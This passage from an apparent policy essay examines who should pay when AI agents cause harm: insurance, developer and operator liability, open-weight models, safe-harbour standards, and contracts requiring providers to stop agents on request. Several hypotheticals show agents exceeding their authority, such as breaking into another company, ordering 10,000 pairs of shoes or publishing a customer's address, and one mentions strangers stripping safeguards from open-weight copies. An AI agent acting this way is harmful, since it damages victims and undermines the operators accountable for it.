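When an operator is hard to find, courts could award damages greater than the harm. If victims succeed 30% of the time, damages of about $33 million would bring the expected saving back to $50,000. Tying agents to a known person or company would raise the 30%. Neither measure helps when the operator has only $1 million, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

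Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. If the operator with $1 million had to buy cover for the full $10 million, the insurer would bear the expected harm and could lower the premium by up to $50,000 for operators who take the precaution. The operator would then spend the $20,000. This works only if the insurer can check who has taken the precaution. Otherwise, careful and careless operators pay the same premium, and an operator again gains nothing from taking the precaution.

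Insurers may also be reluctant to offer cover, because one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They can afford to insure against house fires because few houses burn on the same day. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered insurers optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

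Someone also has to detect operators who don't insure. The Insurance Research Council estimated that about one in seven American drivers was uninsured in 2022, although nearly every state requires insurance and police can stop a car to check. Checking an agent's operator is much harder. Proof of insurance would be easier to enforce at services that can refuse agents without it, such as a supplier's system for taking orders from other companies' software.

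Money also can't repair some harms, however rich the defendant is. If an agent publishes a customer's address, damages can pay for new locks but can't make the address secret again. If an agent working in a hospital causes a death, damages compensate the family but don't undo the death. For harms like these, liability is useful mostly because it encourages operators to take care beforehand, and operators who don't expect to pay will take less care.

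### Whether the model's developer should pay

Victims could recover damages more often if the law made the model's developer liable. A large developer is easy to find and usually has more money than its users. It can also reduce a risk for everyone at once by changing the model, which the retailer can't even inspect. If a developer had to pay for accidents, it could build the cost into its prices, and customers would pay more for models that cause more harm.

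One objection to holding developers liable is that they often don't know how people use their models. If a retailer let its purchasing agent spend without limit and the agent ordered 10,000 pairs of shoes by mistake, the retailer could have prevented this with a simple spending cap. Making the model's developer pay would weaken the retailer's reason to set one.

One way to divide responsibility, set out in Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is to place the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. In the shoe example, that is the retailer. For an agent that breaks into another company while doing harmless office work, it is more likely to be the developer. Hawley's split between design and deployment is roughly the same. Many accidents will involve both a model that misread its instructions and a deployer that gave it too much access, so courts would have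 to divide the blame.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because strangers can retrain copies without the developer's knowledge. Holding developers strictly liable for everything those copies do could end open releases, including ones that hospitals and researchers use to keep their data on their own machines. Supporters of strict liability can reply that a developer who can't recall a model should be more careful before releasing it. That is a fair argument for liability when the developer skipped reasonable tests, but it is much less persuasive when a stranger spent weeks removing the safeguards.

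The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another basis for its case.

At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with Chinese AI. If liability made American models more expensive, some users might switch to Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose developer American courts would struggle to reach. Victims would then be worse off. The size of this effect is unknown, and businesses with assets in the United States might avoid such models because nobody else would share the liability.

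The argument for strict liability seems strongest when the developer hosts the agent, because the developer who pays for the harm can also watch for misuse and stop the agent.

### Protection for those who follow a standard

Liability might discourage a cautious legal department from searching for unapproved agents. If the retailer finds 76 and leaves most of them running, a customer's lawyer could use the search results to show that the retailer knew about the danger.

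Chan and colleagues suggest legal protection for those who follow a standard. A 2018 Ohio law does this for computer security, giving a company that suffers a data breach a defence against some claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A similar law for agents could protect a retailer that searched regularly, limited what its accounts could do, and acted on what it found within a set time.

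The protection makes the search safer for the retailer, but victims may then receive nothing. Its value also depends on the standard. If the standard required only a yearly list of agents, companies would have little reason to do more. A requirement that an outsider can test, such as revoking an agent's access within five minutes, would be harder to meet with paperwork alone. The protection does not benefit an operator whom nobody could sue anyway.

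### Purchasing conditions and approved tools

An organisation can also set conditions before an agent starts work. When the retailer buys the marketing agent, its contract could require the provider to stop the agent within 15 minutes of a request, delete any customer records it has copied, report incidents within a day and carry insurance. The retailer would still depend on the provider to stop the agent, which could take 300 actions in those 15 minutes. But the retailer could claim damages if the provider broke these terms.

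Before paying, the retailer should ask the provider to demonstrate that the agent can be stopped, since a promise to stop it is of little use if the product has no way to do so. How much a buyer can demand depends on its size. A national government can ask for special terms, while a company with a few thousand employees may have to accept the provider's standard contract or buy from someone else.

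Contracts don't help with the analyst, who didn't go through the purchasing department. A ban might not help much either. As a made-up example, suppose 40 employees use unapproved agents. If the retailer bans them, perhaps 20 people stop and the other 20 move their agents to personal devices, where the retailer can do even less. If it instead offers an approved agent that does the same work, perhaps 30 people switch to it and 10 keep their own. More agents are then in use than under the ban, but the retailer can stop 30 of them, and 10 are out of its reach instead of 20.

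The approved agent has to be good enough for people to want it. If getting an account takes three weeks, or the agent can't open the sales system, the analyst will stay with OpenClaw. But the retailer shouldn't give the approved agent every permission people ask for, because 30 agents with broad access could do more damage than 20 hidden ones with little access. Once the approved agent works, the retailer can block the others with less disruption, as the interviewee at the infrastructure operator planned to do. People who still object may need something the approved agent doesn't provide.
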